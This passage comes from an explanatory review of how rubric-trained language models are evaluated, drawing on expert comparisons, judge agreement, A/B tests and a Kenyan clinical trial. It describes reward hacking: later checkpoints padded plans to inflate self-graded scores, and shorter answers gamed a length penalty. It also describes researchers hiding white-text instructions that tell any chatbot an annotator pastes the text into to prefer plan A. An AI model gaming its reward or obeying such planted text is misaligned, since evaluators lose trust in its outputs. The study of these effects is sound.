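The length penalty also casts doubt on the GPT-5.4 result. Cruz and Rey-Blanco calculate that the shorter answers saved about 0.047 in penalty and credit the improvement mainly to this saving, but the score rose by only 0.011. If the reported scores include the penalty, the rubric score before the penalty must have fallen by about 0.036, so the cuts probably removed some content that the criteria rewarded. Cruz and Rey-Blanco argue that the cuts preserved the clinical details, because the number of answers scoring zero fell from 83 to 80, but that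 count would not reveal small losses in the other answers.

They also argue that a penalty on every character is wrong for medicine, where the extra text may be a reference, a caveat or a warning specific to the patient. Their system wrote long answers, so they have an interest in the question, but the objection is reasonable because the formula deducts as much for a paragraph on drug interactions as for a paragraph of padding. FORK is meant to distinguish useful text from padding.

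Because HealthBench Professional penalizes length, a model can raise its score just by giving shorter answers, and can lose points for adding useful detail. Readers need the score before and after the length adjustment, along with the average answer length. Cruz and Rey-Blanco propose having clinicians judge how quality changes with length, which would show whether the penalty matches what doctors value.

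## Blinded comparisons by human experts

A person reading a whole answer can notice faults that the rubric doesn't cover, so some researchers ask experts to compare the answers of two models. In a blinded comparison, the experts don't know which model wrote which answer. Careful researchers also vary which model's answer comes first, because readers may favour one position.

Physicians wrote or checked many of the criteria in the medical studies above, but those studies used language model judges and exams to compare trained models with their starting models. In a more direct test from machine learning research, experts read both models' answers.

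### Research plans compared by machine learning experts

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. A user states a goal, such as automatically improving the documentation that language models read when they use software tools, and the model proposes a method and experiments. The researchers used Llama-4-Maverick to write goals and rubrics from published papers, then Claude-4-Sonnet to choose the best goal from each paper and cut its rubric from 15 criteria to 10. They trained the machine learning version on 6,872 of these goals.

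The training was highly circular, because the training judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The judge checked each criterion against seven general guidelines, which covered matters such as specificity, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost. It gave credit only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of them. The reward was

$$R = \frac{\text{criteria met}}{\text{all criteria}} - \text{penalty}$$

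where the penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required markers, and 0 otherwise. A 700-word plan that meets seven of its ten criteria earns 0.7, and the same plan at 800 words earns −0.3. The researchers added the limit because plans grew much longer in early experiments. The trained model could still use more of its 750 words than the starting model did, but it could not win by writing several extra pages.

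Twenty-five experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared the two models' plans for 100 goals from papers not used in training. Three experts on the topic assessed the plans for each goal. The researchers allowed 45 minutes per assessment, or 225 hours in total.

| Question for the experts | Assessments favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan would be more useful to an average graduate student (from overall scores)? | 70.0% |
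| Which better addresses the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes if followed exactly? | 73.4% |
| Which is the more thorough and robust investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do, how and why? | 43.7% |
| Which has fewer unnecessary steps and less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, with an uncertainty of about 0.2 on each figure. A score of 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes, and 6 means a useful plan that is sometimes vague or wrong. The 70.0% overall preference has a margin of error of 5.3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's abstract describes the 70% as a share of goals, but the results section gives it as a share of individual assessments.

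The trained model's plans were more thorough and more complicated. In medicine, judges working without rubrics also found the trained model's answers more complete and less concise, but they preferred the starting model overall. The machine learning experts accepted the extra complexity, perhaps because thoroughness matters more in a research plan than in a reply to a patient. Goel and colleagues point out that a researcher can remove an unnecessary experiment. It may be harder for a worried parent to tell which medical warnings to ignore. A laboratory with a small budget might weigh feasibility more heavily than these experts did.

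The study shows that the trained model writes better plans, but not that the rubrics caused all of the improvement, because the experts did not compare it with a model trained on a different reward. The evidence on what caused the improvement comes from language model judges. In a smaller experiment graded by Claude-4-Sonnet, the 4-billion-parameter starting model met 12.0% of criteria. It met 29.7% after training with both the specific criteria and the general guidelines in the reward, and about 20% after training with either one alone.

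### How well the study was blinded

The experts' instructions call the plans A and B and say only that AI wrote both, so the experts could not deduce from them which model wrote which plan. The experts recorded their preferences before reading the rubric, so it could not influence their first verdicts. The instructions told them not to change those preferences afterwards.

However, neither the study description nor the instructions mention blinding or a random order. If the trained model's plan was always plan B, for example, the 70% would include any general preference for the second plan. A preference for one position probably could not explain the whole result, because the experts favoured the trained model on soundness but the starting model on feasibility.

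After catching an annotator using a language model during a pilot, the researchers also took steps to make sure that the experts did the work themselves. They hid instructions in white text, which a person would overlook but a chatbot would read if the annotator pasted in the document. One instruction told the chatbot to add the phrase "light-weight to create" to its justification, and two others told it to prefer plan A. The researchers warned that they would remove any annotations made with a chatbot. If an annotator had escaped detection, the instruction to prefer A could have biased the result in a fixed-order study. More importantly, an expert who consults a chatbot is no longer independent of the language model judges that the study is meant to check.

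### What a 70% preference means

A 70% preference over 100 goals can arise in two ways. The trained model might write a clearly better plan for 70 goals and a clearly worse one for the other 30. Reliable experts would then agree on nearly every goal, giving about 70 unanimous wins and 30 unanimous losses. Alternatively, the trained model might have a modest advantage on every goal, with each expert choosing its plan 70% of the time. If the three experts chose independently, there would be about 34 unanimous wins ($100 \times 0.7^3$) and 3 unanimous losses ($100 \times 0.3^3$).

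The study had 31 unanimous wins and 2 unanimous losses, which is very close to the second case. Equal scores may have reduced both counts slightly, but they are unlikely to have reduced 30 unanimous losses to 2. Training therefore probably gave the model a modest advantage on most goals, and the experts' disagreements about individual goals seem to be mostly noise.

This affects how to read the agreement between the experts and a jury of three language models, which compared the same plans under the same guidelines. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

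$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side chooses the trained model. The jury's majority matched the experts' majority on 69.2% of goals, but kappa was only 0.297, which implies that about 56% agreement was expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with experts' majority | Kappa | Prefers trained model, machine learning goals | Prefers trained model, medical goals |
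|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.441 | 62.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.9% | 0.269 | 80.0% | 69.1% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.076 | 51.8% | 28.5% |

Raw agreement can be misleading when the judge and the experts both usually choose the same model. On the question about research outcomes, Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the experts 75.6% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.012. It mostly shared their preference for the trained model and was hardly better than chance at identifying the exceptions.

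Even an excellent jury could have a low kappa if the experts' verdicts on individual goals were largely noise. The estimate is also imprecise, at 0.297 plus or minus about 0.2. The experts' 70% preference falls within the three judges' range of 52% to 80%, so the jury is more useful for estimating an average than for deciding individual cases.

The medical results are harder to interpret because the researchers could run a human study in only one field. For medical research goals, they trained a separate model and scored it with rubrics built in the same way. All three judges found that this model met more criteria than its starting model, with gains of 3.8 to 7.7 points. But when Claude-4-Sonnet compared whole plans, it preferred the starting model's 71.5% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same reversal with medical answers. The other two judges still preferred the trained model,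 and the machine learning experts' verdict does not settle which judge is right about medicine.

The model trained on medical goals also improved on machine learning goals, with a 15% relative gain over the starting model's score. Goel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned what makes a good research plan in general. It could also have learned what scores well under this rubric-writing process, since the same process produced the criteria for every field.

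### The checkpoint that the experts compared

During training, the self-graded score kept rising, but at about step 120 it began to diverge from the score given by Claude-4-Sonnet, which did not supply rewards. Plans from later in training contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect was inflating the self-graded score. They chose the checkpoint from step 100 for the main results, so the experts saw an early version of the model. Their 70% preference is therefore evidence for rubric training that stops early and limits length, but it does not show what they would have thought of a model trained until its self-graded score levelled off.

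The training judge rated the plans as more efficient in cost and effort as training went on, while Claude-4-Sonnet rated them as less efficient. The experts' 36.4% on feasibility supports Claude-4-Sonnet's rating, even though Claude-4-Sonnet agreed least with the experts on overall preference. A judge can therefore be a poor substitute for experts overall and still detect a particular fault.

The researchers used Claude-4-Sonnet to make choices during development and ran the human study only once, afterward. This is good practice, because repeatedly adjusting the model until experts approved would have inflated their final preference for it.

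The ICML 2026 version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds a comparison with xAI's Grok-4-Thinking. Its abstract reports that experts preferred the trained model's plans for 59.6% of goals. The jury had scored the two models about equally on the rubrics, at 31.4% and 30.5% of criteria met. The abstract gives no sample size or interval. With 300 independent assessments, as in the main study, the 95% interval would run from about 54% to 65%. With 100, it would run from about 50% to 69%, which would not rule out a tie.

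### Thirty pairs of research reports

Zhu and colleagues documented their blinding better but ran a much smaller study. For each of 30 questions, they collected one report from their model, DeepRubric-8B, and one from DR Tulu-8B. They removed the models' names and balanced the order in which the two reports appeared. Three evaluators with research experience compared each pair on factual support, citation quality and overall preference, and could record a tie. The majority decided each result.

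The usual test for such results is the sign test, which ignores ties and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. With 30 untied pairs, a two-sided test needs 21 wins to fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=21}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\frac{1}{2^{30}} \approx 0.043$$

With 20 wins, the p-value is 0.099. Ties reduce the number of pairs that count, so the actual study requires a higher share of wins.

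| Dimension | DeepRubric wins | Ties | DeepRubric losses | Wins needed for p < 0.05 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and evidential support | 15 | 8 | 7 | 17 of 22 | 0.13 |
| Citation quality | 11 | 12 | 7 | 14 of 18 | 0.48 |
| Overall preference | 12 | 10 | 8 | 15 of 20 | 0.50 |

DeepRubric won more often than it lost on all three dimensions, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The overall result is compatible with experts preferring DeepRubric in anywhere from about 36% to 81% of untied pairs, so it can't establish that the models are equally good either, although their average scores on three benchmarks were almost identical (68.3 and 68.2). Zhu and colleagues describe the study as a directional check and do not claim to measure the size of the difference.

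A study of this size would often miss a real difference. If experts truly prefer one model in 70% of untied pairs, as in the main co-scientist result, a study with 30 such pairs would reach significance only 59% of the time. If the true preference were 60%, it would reach significance 18% of the time. Detecting a preference 80% of the time takes about 50 untied pairs if the true preference is 70%, and about 200 if it is 60%.

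DR Tulu-8B is also trained with rubrics, so the study compares two ways of making rubrics and would not test rubric training itself even with more pairs. If both models learned to pad their reports, the padding would largely cancel out in the comparison. Showing whether reports improved overall would require a comparison with the starting model. A good test of rubric training would combine this study's anonymous reports and balanced order with the co-scientist study's larger sample and starting-model comparison.

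### Ways that experts can repeat the rubric's mistakes

Experts are less independent when they judge on the dimensions that training rewarded. Half of DeepRubric's reward came from rubrics and a fifth from citation quality, and two of the three questions its evaluators answered concerned factual support and citations. Those are reasonable questions about a research report, but an evaluator who has to choose the better-cited report may overlook that it is harder to read, and no question asked specifically about length or clarity. If the co-scientist study had asked experts only about requirements and soundness, it would have missed the trained model's losses on clarity and feasibility.

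Marking answers against a rubric is a weaker check than comparing whole answers. After giving their preferences, the machine learning experts in the co-scientist study marked both plans against the rubric and judged that the starting model met 73.8% of criteria and the trained model 79.8%. The language model jury used the rubrics on the full set of 685 test goals and gave average scores of 25.6% and 31.4%. Both gains are about six points, but the experts' gain is 8% of the starting score and the jury's is 23%. Stricter grading alone can therefore make a relative improvement look three times as large.

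The experts were told to be strict, but they tended to credit a criterion if the plan addressed it at all. The jury's members agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' "unmet" marks but only 22% to 49% of their "met" marks. The jury may have been too harsh, but crediting partly met criteria was also the most common error that Mahmoud and colleagues found in their training judges. If experts make the same error, they will confirm credit that the model got for partly meeting a criterion.

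The experts also judged 84% of the rubric's criteria necessary for a good plan. This suggests that the criteria were relevant, but it doesn't show what the rubric left out. Someone who checks ten sensible criteria about an experiment may not notice that none of them covers whether the experiment is affordable.

Time limits what experts can verify. In 45 minutes, each expert had to read a goal and two plans, answer five comparison questions, score both plans and explain the scores. They then rated ten criteria and checked both plans against each one. They could spot a missing control group but could not run the experiments, so their answers about research outcomes were predictions. In medicine, a physician who doesn't look up an invented drug interaction may count it as useful detail. Confident, specific errors can therefore raise ratings from experts as well as from language models. A better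 study would give reviewers time and sources to check claims, or have a separate person check them first.

### When physicians disagree with one another

Borgohain and Mariathas also examined why physicians disagreed on some HealthBench cases. They analyzed verdicts on single criteria rather than preferences between whole answers, but their analysis is still useful for planning a medical comparison.

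Recruiting different physicians would probably not reduce disagreement much. Removing the votes of seven physicians who were unusually strict or lenient changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians also disagreed about as often within their apparent specialty as outside it, though this is weak evidence because their specialties were inferred from the cases they had graded.

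Missing information had a clearer effect. HealthBench's physicians had separately labelled some prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians apparently agreed on how to handle a question that medicine can't settle, but not on how to handle one that left out the patient's age or symptoms. Researchers could make a comparison more consistent by adding such details to the prompts, but the gain would be limited because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Adding the details would also remove some of the most informative questions, such as "My baby has a fever", which tests whether a model asks for what it needs or gives the parent too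 much advice.

The remaining 81.8% of the variation in verdicts, at the case level, could come from details of each case or from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. The data cannot separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined the same breast biopsies repeated their diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. Researchers could measure this inconsistency in a model comparison by showing each physician a few pairs a second time, with the order within each pair reversed.

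The number of readers also matters. In 94.1% of the HealthBench cases, only two physicians gave a verdict, so almost every disagreement was a tie. A third reader breaks such ties, but the majority can still be wrong. If each reader independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. When readers are this inconsistent, adding questions improves an estimate of the average preference more than adding readers does, but extra readers are essential for deciding whether a particular answer is dangerous.

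Disagreement was highest on criteria about seeking context (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%). Rubric-trained models have also done worse than their starting models in these areas. Liu, Harrington and colleagues found this for emergencies, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found it for the consensus criteria. A medical study that samples questions at random would include relatively few of these cases, and its physicians would disagree most about them. To detect harm there, researchers would need to add emergency and incomplete questions, assign more than two physicians to each, and report the results separately from the overall preference.

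## Evidence from real users and real outcomes

Language model judges, exams and expert readers assess a model's answers, but not what happens to the people who use those answers. To show that rubric training helps users, researchers would have to train two copies of one starting model on the same prompts, one with rubric rewards and the other with a different reward, such as the same judge's overall rating. They would then randomly assign each user to one of the copies and record outcomes, such as whether a customer contacts the company again about the same problem or whether a patient recovers. Companies call a randomized comparison on a live product an A/B test.

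None of the published tests described here meets this standard. Several companies have tested rubric-trained models on live users, but they changed other parts of the system or the training at the same time. Companies also keep many A/B tests private, so an unpublished test may meet the standard.

### Search engines

The closest published test comes from WeChat Search, the search engine inside the Chinese messaging app. For *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University and WeChat's owner, Tencent, trained a model to write the search engine's AI answers. For each prompt, a generator model reads several answers from the current version of the model and writes weighted criteria to distinguish them. A second model checks each answer against the criteria, and the reward is the weighted share met.

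The generator earns a reward for criteria that some answers meet and others do not. The reward is the share of answers that meet the criterion times the share that do not, so in a set of eight answers, a criterion that four meet earns 0.25 and one that all eight meet earns nothing. Because a criterion could separate the answers on something trivial, the generator also earns a reward for reproducing the known ranking of another set of answers.

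The A/B test compared the new model with the previous production model, which used the same underlying Tencent model. Total search volume, time spent by users and the number of positive user behaviours all showed statistically significant increases. Tencent then moved all traffic to the new model, which answers tens of millions of requests a day. The researchers withheld the exact figures as confidential.

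The researchers identify the old model only as the previous production model. It may have differed from the new model in training data and length of training as well as reward, and it may also have been trained on rubrics. The outcomes are also ambiguous. People search more when an engine is useful, but also when the first answer doesn't help. They spend more time on longer answers, which are the most common side effect of rubric training. A count of positive behaviours can rise with the number of searches even if the share of satisfied users stays the same.

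The paper includes the right comparison between rewards, but only offline, with a language model judging the results instead of users choosing between them. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B with several rewards and tested them on AlpacaEval. The untrained model scored 38.5, the best copy trained with a conventional reward model scored 50.6, the copy trained with fixed rubrics scored 58.5, and the copy trained with the new rubrics scored 67.1.

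Tencent ran another test on Yuanbao Search, which also answers questions with a language model. In *From Relevance to Utility*, Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train the parts of the system that find documents, rank them and choose the three to eight that the answering model reads. In a 14-day test on 5% of traffic, the new system improved answer quality by 8.52% over the production system. This figure comes from good, same or bad ratings of the answers, so it doesn't measure what users did. The researchers didn't use rubrics to train the model that writes the answers. Like the search-query experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the test therefore supports using rubrics to choose evidence, but it can't show whether they teach a model to write better advice.

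### Customer service

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has published quantitative outcomes. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a customer service model to imitate reasoning and replies based on expert dialogues, then gave it two rounds of reinforcement learning with more supervised training in between. They randomly assigned users to the production model or a new one, and counted how many sessions users marked as resolved and how many passed to a human agent. Each row compares one new model with the production model.

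| Setting | New model | Sessions | Marked as resolved | Passed to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community support | Supervised training only | 5,000 | +11.79% | −2.55% |
| Community support | After reinforcement learning | 14,100 | +28.92% | −6.08% |
| Livestreams | Supervised training only | 17,600 | +8.10% | −1.88% |
| Livestreams | After reinforcement learning | 8,800 | +18.42% | −7.12% |

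All four results are statistically significant. The model gained more in both settings after reinforcement learning, which suggests that this training helped. But these are separate tests against the production model, not a direct comparison of the two new models.

The rubric was also only one of nine parts of the final reward, alongside dialogue quality, company policy, tool use, format, length, forbidden terms, business risk and invented facts. On the company's own benchmark, the supervised model scored 71.08 out of 100, a version trained further without the rubric scored 81.88, and the final model scored 83.64, so most of the improvement probably came from other parts of the training. An online test of the version without the rubric would have come much closer to the missing comparison.

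The benchmark is largely circular. It scores the same qualities that the reward covers, and the researchers built the risk and invented-fact rewards from the benchmark's detection methods. The online results are therefore evidence that a gain on a circular test can accompany a gain for users. The length penalty may be one reason the two gains occurred together. Benchmark replies averaged 164 tokens for the supervised model, 212 after the first round of reinforcement learning, which had no length penalty, and 156 for the final model.

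Users' own reports that a problem was solved are better evidence than a judge's opinion, but they also have weaknesses. A politer model might persuade more people to report a problem as solved without solving more problems. A drop in sessions passed to human agents could mean that the model solved more problems or that more customers gave up. Conversations also became over 20% shorter, which fits either explanation. Counting how many customers came back with the same problem within a week would help distinguish the two.

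### When the rubric and the clicks disagree

In *AgenticGen*, Bu, Song and colleagues (2026) compared a rubric with a measure of user behaviour on TikTok advertisements. Their system chooses a strategy for a product and writes instructions for a video generator. They trained one reward model to predict which of two videos would get more clicks, and another to choose the better video by written quality standards. The second model learned from pairs on which three human annotators agreed. It assesses each video as a whole instead of adding up criteria.

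A version trained only on the quality standards won 60.24% of comparisons under the rubric-based model but 50.78% under the click-based model, so its improvement by the rubric carried over very little to predicted clicks. The rubric could still be right, because the researchers wanted it to catch faults that clicks miss. Users may respond well to a video despite visual glitches or a misleading hook.

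The final system used both rewards. In an A/B test against the supervised version, it raised the click rate by 2.72% and the rate of conversions, such as purchases, by 2.63%. The test has a good baseline, but the effect could have come from either reward or from an earlier stage of training on click data.

*QUBRIC* (2026) compared a shopping assistant trained only on checkable rewards with one trained on rubrics written for each query. Helpfulness scores rose from 55.11 to 67.64 on 200 shopping conversations, but a language model assigned the scores and no shoppers were involved. The per-query rubrics also led the model to recommend the same product twice and invent product identifiers, problems that general rubrics largely fixed.

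Gains in offline scores may or may not reach users, as two studies of rewards other than rubrics show. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), a recommendation model improved on some measures from a learned reward model, but a live test of about two weeks found no significant change in the main engagement measures. *R^3* (2026) trained a model to rewrite advertisements to comply with platform rules, with rewards for compliance, small edits and coherence. Over three days, advertisers adopted its rewrites 21% more often, in relative terms, than those of a supervised Qwen3-8B model.

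### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Medical outcomes matter more than clicks but are much harder to measure. The best deployment evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya. Its AI Consult tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and offers advice on diagnosis and treatment. OpenAI and Penda studied 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025).

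A later trial also followed patients after their visits. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma, to work with or without the tool, which used GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts determined from what happened to each patient. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

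| Outcome | Source | Change in odds with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | Expert review of 2,000 visits | 71% higher (25% to 134% higher) |
| High patient satisfaction | Survey of 826 patients | 2% higher (30% lower to 49% higher) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 9,347 patients | 23% lower (45% lower to 8% higher) |

The experts saw a clear improvement in the notes, but patients reported no difference in satisfaction. The effect on treatment failure was uncertain. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, at 2.2% compared with 2.0%, but the odds of failure were lower after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians. A researcher who measured only the notes would have been much more confident that the tool helped patients than the trial justifies.

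The trial compared a tool with no tool, so it provides no evidence about rubric training. It also can't show whether HealthBench scores predict results in clinics, because it used only GPT-4o and didn't compare a higher-scoring model with a lower-scoring one. None of the deployment studies described here makes that comparison. OpenAI reports that performance on HealthBench doubled from GPT-4o to its later model o3, but that adoption in real care has been slow.

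Clinicians also decide whether to act on the model's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them. If clinicians ignore much of the advice, even a large difference between two models will have a small effect on patients.

A trial comparing two models would therefore need many patients. The researchers estimate that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 21,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. The number could be higher because each clinician treats many patients. If the difference between a rubric-trained model and another model were half as large, the trial would need about 92,000. The researchers considered extending their trial to detect rarer events, such as deaths and hospital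 admissions, but decided against it because it might have taken more than 100,000 patients.

The results may also differ when patients use a model without a clinician, as they do in most HealthBench conversations. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* comments on new research that includes a randomized study of the public. In it, Ranji advises patients not to use publicly available models for diagnosis or triage. He points out that clinicians learn to diagnose from unstructured and incomplete information. Rubric-trained models have often done worse on questions that leave out important details.

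### Votes and satisfaction

User votes avoid much of the circularity because the voters haven't seen the training rubric. On a public arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and chooses one. But arena rankings compare models that also differ in size, data and other ways. To isolate the effect of rubric training, a developer would have to enter two versions of a model that differ only in their training reward and disclose the difference. Training studies more often report results on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers instead of users.

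Votes and ratings are also biased. People often ask questions they can't answer themselves, so they may miss an invented drug interaction, but they can easily see headings, length and a confident tone. In Liu and Wang's experiment, most of a model's gain on Arena-Hard disappeared after scores were adjusted for length and formatting, although the effect on human voters could be larger or smaller.

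In the Kenyan trial, experts rated the treatment plans as better, but patients' satisfaction did not change. The patients never saw the tool, and many could not have known whether a plan was appropriate. Satisfaction can therefore stay the same when care improves, and it could also stay the same when care gets worse.

Results also depend on which behaviour researchers measure. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compared a new conversational model with the production model for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. The new model raised the share of users who returned on day seven by 2.60 percentage points but did not change the time users spent in conversation. Neither measure shows whether the conversations helped the users.

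### Outcomes that are cheap to observe

Companies with many users could run the missing comparison without building anything new. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes production A/B tests for every model update and every promising change to the training recipe, and replacing an overall rating with a rubric reward is such a change. Based on the uncertainty in the conversational experiment, a test with 6,700 users per group would detect a difference of about 2.3 points in day-seven retention 80% of the time.

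Clicks need more care because they are rare. Bu and colleagues required at least 1,000 views for each video and trained their click model on the best and worst of 12 videos for the same product. Suppose all 12 had a true click rate of 2%. After 1,000 views each, the luckiest would have about 27 clicks and the unluckiest about 13, so one would appear twice as good as the other by chance.

Some outcomes are more informative because they show whether advice worked. A customer service company can record whether the same customer returns with the same problem, and a writing tool can record whether people keep the text it suggests. Experts in the co-scientist study predicted which research plan would lead to better results, but nobody carried the plans out. Many machine learning experiments take only hours on one computer. Researchers could choose some goals that can be tested this quickly, have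 people carry out two competing plans for each goal without knowing the source of either, and compare the results. Those people would have to follow the plans closely, since a skilled researcher might fix a bad plan along the way.

Medical referrals are another practical outcome to measure. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a possible heart defect in an infant and credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but clinics could routinely collect the same information. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians referred 34% of eligible children to a nutritionist with the tool and 29% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures don't show whether the children went.

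A rubric can give credit for recommending a referral but not for its result. Clinic records can show whether the patient went and whether the specialist found anything. If a rubric-trained model referred twice as many people to specialists and the specialists found no more illness, the records would show it even if every judge had marked the referral criterion as met.
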